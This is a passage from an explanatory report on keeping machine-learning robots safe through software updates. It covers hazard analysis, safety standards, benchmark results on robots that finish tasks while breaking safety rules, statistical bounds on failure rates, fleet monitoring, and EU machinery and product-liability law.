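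| Done when unsafe | A robot restarts into the new version while it is carrying medicine through a fire door | A robot installs new behaviour only when it is parked, empty and out of the way |
| Done too early or too late | A robot gets a new driving model a day before the map that the model relies on | A robot switches to a model and its map together, and refuses untested combinations |
| Stopped too soon | The power fails and leaves the robot with half of the new weights | A robot keeps the old version until it has stored and checked the whole new one |

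The requirements need the same scrutiny as the action. If a robot had to stay parked until it had the latest fix, a failed update server could stop deliveries in every hospital at once. The first requirement therefore only limits the robot's speed.

In the last step, analysts ask how a robot could break a requirement even though everyone followed the procedure. For example, if the server counts a robot as updated once the download finishes, the company may believe it has repaired the whole fleet while some robots still run the old model. The version report therefore has to come from the software controlling the robot.

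Feng and colleagues place STPA among methods that concentrate on a robot's hardware and system software rather than on the learned model or the cloud. That may be how engineers have mostly used it, but the example suggests that it also suits cloud updates well. However, STPA gives no probabilities, and only testing can reveal that a particular neural network mistakes a glass door for open floor.

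### What the main standards add

If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian because a camera cable has come loose, the problem belongs to functional safety, which deals with hardware faults and programming errors. The general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 is the version for road vehicles. Engineers give each safety function an integrity level based on how much safety depends on it. At the third of the four levels in IEC 61508, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours.

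Functional safety offers little help if low sun hides the pedestrian from a camera that is working properly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then try to discover unknown hazards and make the known ones harmless. Because they can never find every hazard, they have to argue that few enough unknown ones remain, which rare situations make difficult.

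UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, concerns the argument as a whole. Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco power cut, was its main author. A company has to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the hospital robots, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** The robots are acceptably safe in these three hospitals with version 12 of the driving model.
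- **Reason:** Version 12 cannot make a robot exceed walking pace, because a separate controller limits the speed.
- **Evidence:** Engineers sent the controller 10,000 excessive speed commands, and it blocked all of them.
- **Assumption:** The corridors are lit at night. The robots measure the brightness and report any dark corridor.

The last item is perhaps the most useful, because it gives the company a measurement that can prove the argument wrong after release. UL 4600 lists topics that the argument must address, and an independent assessor looks for gaps. It doesn't require a particular crash rate or number of test miles. The weakness is that a company can write a persuasive case for a product it already wants to sell, so a lot depends on how independent and stubborn the assessor is.

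ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it derive requirements for the learned part from those for the whole vehicle. They also set requirements for the training data, check it and maintain it. They write an assurance argument for the AI and keep monitoring it in use. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full ISO standard.

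ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and is not mainly about AI. The new edition makes functional safety requirements more explicit, adds cybersecurity where it affects safety, and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body. These limits apply however the robot's movements are computed, so they remain meaningful when a new model arrives from the cloud. But the standard does not cover medical robots, consumer products or robots that provide services to the public, so it excludes most robots that members of the public encounter.

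### Simulation and fault injection

In a simulator, engineers can run the same scene thousands of times, start every version from the same position, and let a robot hit a virtual child. They can also cause faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. To test the hospital robots' updates, they could cut the power at random moments during installation, change one character in the file, supply last month's map, or delay the server's replies.

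Testing one fault at a time is not enough, as Liu and Thapa Magar showed with a delay and a turned camera. But with ten kinds of disturbance at four strengths each, there are 40 single tests, 720 pairs and nearly 10 million combinations in total. Testing all the pairs is feasible in simulation and seems a reasonable minimum. Beyond that, engineers have to choose combinations of disturbances that share a likely cause, such as a power cut that darkens a building and disables its Wi-Fi.

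A simulator also has its own errors. The one used in the benchmark described next calculates contact forces only once per time step, which smooths out short, hard impacts. Testers still have to confirm the most important results on real robots.

### Robots that finish the job unsafely

Most benchmarks for robots trained with machine learning measure only whether the robot completed its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reran standard simulated tasks and also checked whether the robot broke safety rules. For example, the robot broke a rule if it pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, moved an object that wasn't part of the task by more than 5 millimetres, or tilted an object it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. The benchmark dropped rules that made no sense for a task, such as the tilt rule for putting a bottle in a wine rack.

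They tested 18 models on tabletop tasks and nine on kitchen tasks, 24 different models in all. The table shows a selection.

| Tasks and model | Completed | Broke a rule | Completed but broke a rule | Share of completed attempts that broke a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop, OpenVLA | 69.4% | 22.6% | 10.8% | 16% |
| Tabletop, π0.5 | 96.6% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 22% |
| Tabletop, VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 18.0% | 17.0% | 17% |
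| Kitchen, π0 | 32.4% | 55.9% | 12.3% | 38% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 42.3% | 48.8% | 19.8% | 47% |
| Kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 46% |

VLA-Adapter had the best safety record on the tabletop tasks but still broke a rule in 18% of attempts. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed almost twice as many tasks as π0.5 but broke the rules about equally often. Ordinary training does not encourage a robot to be more careful, so a company that tracked only the success rate might reasonably, but wrongly, assume that the robot had become so.

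How serious this is depends on the rules, since moving a salt shaker by 6 millimetres is not an emergency. On one group of tabletop tasks, Fan and colleagues found that π0.5 completed the task but broke a rule in 14.5% of attempts. Liu and Thapa Magar tested a version of the same model on the same tasks and found such attempts in at most 5% of episodes, even with a turned camera and a long delay. Their rules allowed an object to move by 2 centimetres and did not cover tilting, which probably explains much of the difference. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every model broke a rule every time it succeeded, so the task or the rule may be at fault.

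The comparisons between models are more reliable, because the rankings changed little when the researchers moved the limits moderately. The problem also occurred outside simulation. In a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 completed attempts were unsafe, so the true share could plausibly be from about 6% to 34%. None of the simulated scenes contained a person, so the results are not direct evidence about injuries.

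Training can make attempts safer. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of successful attempts, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe one. The share of attempts that broke no rule rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The gain in safety outweighs the small loss in success, but they measured safety with the same rules they had used for training.

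*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and ends an attempt as a failure at the first safety violation. It therefore records no unsafe successes, but it shows how robots fail when safety is part of the task. In the hardest tests with human hands, the robot arm had to get past a hand holding an unfamiliar object. After training on collision-free demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts and collided in 10.0%. In most of the rest, it apparently did nothing dangerous. The robots often halted, wavered until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner given exact information about the scene succeeded without a collision in 87% of attempts, so most of the tasks were possible.

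Here too, safety got worse with little change in the success rate. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects in one group of tests, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another benchmark, found that weaker models fail more dangerously. The results from Fan and colleagues fit this finding, since 58% of failed attempts broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones.

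### How many trials without a failure are enough?

Suppose a robot completes $n$ trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of such a perfect record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the 300 perfect scans in the carotid artery example, the shortcut gives 1%. It slightly overestimates the risk for small samples, and for the eight gallbladders in *SRT-H* it gives 37.5% instead of 31%.

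Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at RAND, applied this to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, it would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275{,}000{,}000$$

miles without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

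Even a car that is twice as safe as human drivers would cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of completing that distance without one. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the test miles resemble later use, so it would mean little if the cars had driven only on dry roads in Arizona.

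The integrity levels have the same problem. Showing by testing alone that a function fails less than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a failure, or more than three years for 1,000 robots running continuously. Engineers therefore rely heavily on evidence about how they designed and checked the function. This works reasonably well for a speed limiter with a few hundred lines of code, but much less well for a neural network, because nobody can read its logic the way they can read code.

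Large fleets have made it more practical to drive the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. A fleet that drives a million miles a day covers 275 million miles in nine months, although its software may have changed by then.

### How much evidence survives an update?

The strictest rule treats each new version as a new driver, so none of the miles driven by earlier versions count. If the fleet in the example gets new software every month, each version drives about 30 million miles. A month without a death then shows only that the death rate is below 10 per 100 million miles, which is about nine times the human rate. Under this rule, no company could prove that its current version is safe, and companies would have a reason to leave known faults unrepaired to protect their records.

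If an update only corrects a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen, passing the old tests is enough to show that all the evidence from the previous version still applies. It is not enough for a retrained model, because retraining can damage a skill that no test covers. Waymo's August 2025 release presumably passed its tests before the cars began to drive past stopped school buses.

Bayesian methods offer a compromise. Assessors start with a probability for each possible failure rate and revise it as new data arrives, so they can let the old record count for something. In the simplest version, they give each old mile a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

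$$p_{95} \approx \frac{3}{w\,m_{\text{old}} + m_{\text{new}}}$$

With 275 million perfect miles on the old version and a weight $w$ of 0.9, the new version needs another 27.5 million perfect miles to reach the same bound. With a weight of 0.5, it needs 137.5 million. The formula does not determine $w$, and a company will tend to consider its update more minor than a critic would.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) showed that even an assessor who is certain that the new version is better cannot safely give it the old version's odds. Suppose the old version has a 90% chance of being practically perfect and a 10% chance of containing a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 trips. An update leaves the perfect case unchanged and makes failures from the possible fault ten times rarer, so the new version is no worse in either case.

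Suppose each version now completes 3,000 trips without a failure. The old fault would stay hidden that long only 5% of the time, so the chance that the old version contains it falls to 0.6%. The rarer fault would stay hidden 74% of the time, so the chance that the new version contains it is still 7.6%. The expected failure rate is therefore 5.5 per million trips for the old version and 7.6 for the new one. Because the update made the fault rarer and so harder to catch, an assessor who reused the old odds for the new version would be too optimistic.

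Evidence gathered before a software update probably shouldn't all be given the same weight afterwards. Waymo's change to how its software predicts other road users didn't affect the evidence about tyres and brakes, but it weakened the evidence about junctions and made the evidence about school buses worthless. An assessor can identify which situations an update could affect and keep the evidence about the rest.

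This is a further argument for putting a simple, unchanging controller or safety filter on the robot. If the learned model makes a dangerous request $d$ times an hour, and the filter misses a share $f$ of them, the rate of harm is

$$r = d \times f$$

Measuring $f$ takes years, but an update to the model does not change the filter. Engineers can quickly measure $d$, which may change with every update. If 1,000 robots each work ten hours a day and the filter normally intervenes twice per 100 hours, there are about 200 interventions a day. If an update doubles that number, the company will know by the first evening. The argument fails if the new model makes a different kind of dangerous request that the filter is worse at catching, so engineers need to look at what the filter blocked as well as how often.

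When a robot's model weights are streamed, each version of the model may run for only a few minutes, so the safety case has to rely almost entirely on the parts of the system that stay the same.

### Watching the fleet after release

Serious accidents are too rare to show quickly that an update has made a fleet less safe. Suppose a fleet normally has one a month and the company investigates any month with four or more, which would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If an update doubles the true rate, there is only a 14% chance that the first month will prompt an investigation. For a minor event that normally happens ten times a month, such as very hard braking, the company could investigate any month with 17 or more. That would happen by chance in about 3% of months, but if the rate doubled, there would be a 78% chance of it happening in the first month.

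Companies therefore do better to track warning signs that occur often, provided that these are related to harm. For example, a new version of a driverless car's software that brakes less often may drive more smoothly, or it may no longer detect pedestrians.

Outsiders have much less information. Mandatory reports mostly cover crashes, injuries and known defects. As with surgical robots, these reports don't give a reliable failure rate, because only the company knows how many situations its robots handled correctly, and with which version. Companies have understandable reasons to withhold some of this information, including customer privacy and competition. But three figures for each release would reveal few secrets: how far the fleet drove, how often it met a few agreed situations, such as a stopped school bus, and how often it handled them wrongly. Regulators could ask for these figures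 without seeing any source code.

### Machines that change after sale in European law

Product safety law traditionally sets requirements for a machine as it leaves the factory. The European Union has rewritten two laws to deal with machines that change later. The first is the Machinery Regulation, formally the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). It covers industrial arms and many other working robots, but not aircraft, most cars or household appliances such as robot vacuums. Surgical robots fall mainly under medical device law.

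The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so in early December 2026 it does not yet bind manufacturers. Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) gives 14 January, the date in the original text, which the EU later corrected.

Manufacturers' risk assessments will have to cover foreseen software updates and any intended change in the machine's behaviour over its lifetime. The loss, return or fluctuation of a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. An emergency stop must work at all times, and only "an appropriate operation" may release it. Yarbo's lawnmower probably would not have met that requirement, because a stranger could release its stop from another continent.

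Under the European rule, anyone who changes a machine, physically or digitally, in a way the manufacturer did not foresee must assess it again if the change creates a new or greater risk that calls for significant new protection. Because the rule covers only unforeseen changes, a manufacturer might declare that it foresees monthly retraining and treat every later model as planned. Something like the American predetermined change control plan for medical devices would make the European rule much firmer.

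Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an outside assessor. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The Regulation gives their dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as the reasons.

It is unclear which systems count as "self-evolving", because the Regulation has no technical definition of the term, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. One unclear case is a camera system that stops a robot arm when it detects a person, if the manufacturer trained it once and then fixed its weights. The system could fall outside the term because it cannot change itself. However, the Regulation's exemption is for software "incapable of learning or evolving" that its makers programmed only to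 carry out certain automated functions, and nobody programmed this detector in the ordinary sense. If fixed weights are exempt, the rule will miss nearly every learned safety component on sale. A wider reading that includes these components seems closer to the law's purpose, because they remain opaque and dependent on data after training stops.

The rule also covers only software that performs a safety function. A model that controls a laundry-folding robot arm may not need an outside assessor if a conventional filter keeps the arm away from people. This gives manufacturers a useful incentive to keep safety functions separate from the model.

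The Regulation also requires manufacturers to keep records. According to the trade association CEMA, they must store data each time safety software makes a decision. They must keep this data for one year, and the log of safety software installed after sale for five years. Authorities can request these records to check whether a machine complies, but the public has no general right to see them.

In July 2026, the European Union passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which takes machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk products. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

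Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that moving machinery from one law to another leaves a two-year gap in workers' protection. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record that could explain why. The gap is a fair concern, but the move is not its main cause, because the same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products to the same day in August 2028. Ståhl and Romani argue more convincingly that manufacturers may follow technical standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

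### Who pays when an update causes harm?

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers compensation and applies to cars, drones and medical robots as well as machinery. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale or into service after that date.

Under the old directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. That defence could help a manufacturer whose robot became defective only after an update. The new directive removes the defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service under the manufacturer's control, or where the manufacturer failed to supply an update the product needed to stay safe. A court deciding whether a product was defective must also consider the effect of any ability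 the product has to keep learning after sale.

The directive treats software as a product. A digital service that a product needs, such as a continuous supply of traffic data, can also count as part of that product, but an ordinary internet connection does not. However, if a robot becomes dangerous because it loses its connection, a court could find the robot itself defective. In Europe, a manufacturer whose driverless car lost its connection and stopped on a railway crossing would therefore have trouble blaming the phone company.

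Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when all the logs are on the company's servers. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

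A robot sold before the deadline generally stays under the 1985 rules, even if it receives updates for years. An update that changes the robot substantially may be an exception, because under the new directive a substantially modified product counts as having gone on sale on the day of the modification. Courts will have to decide how much a robot's behaviour must change to count as a substantial modification, and whether a new set of weights can be enough.
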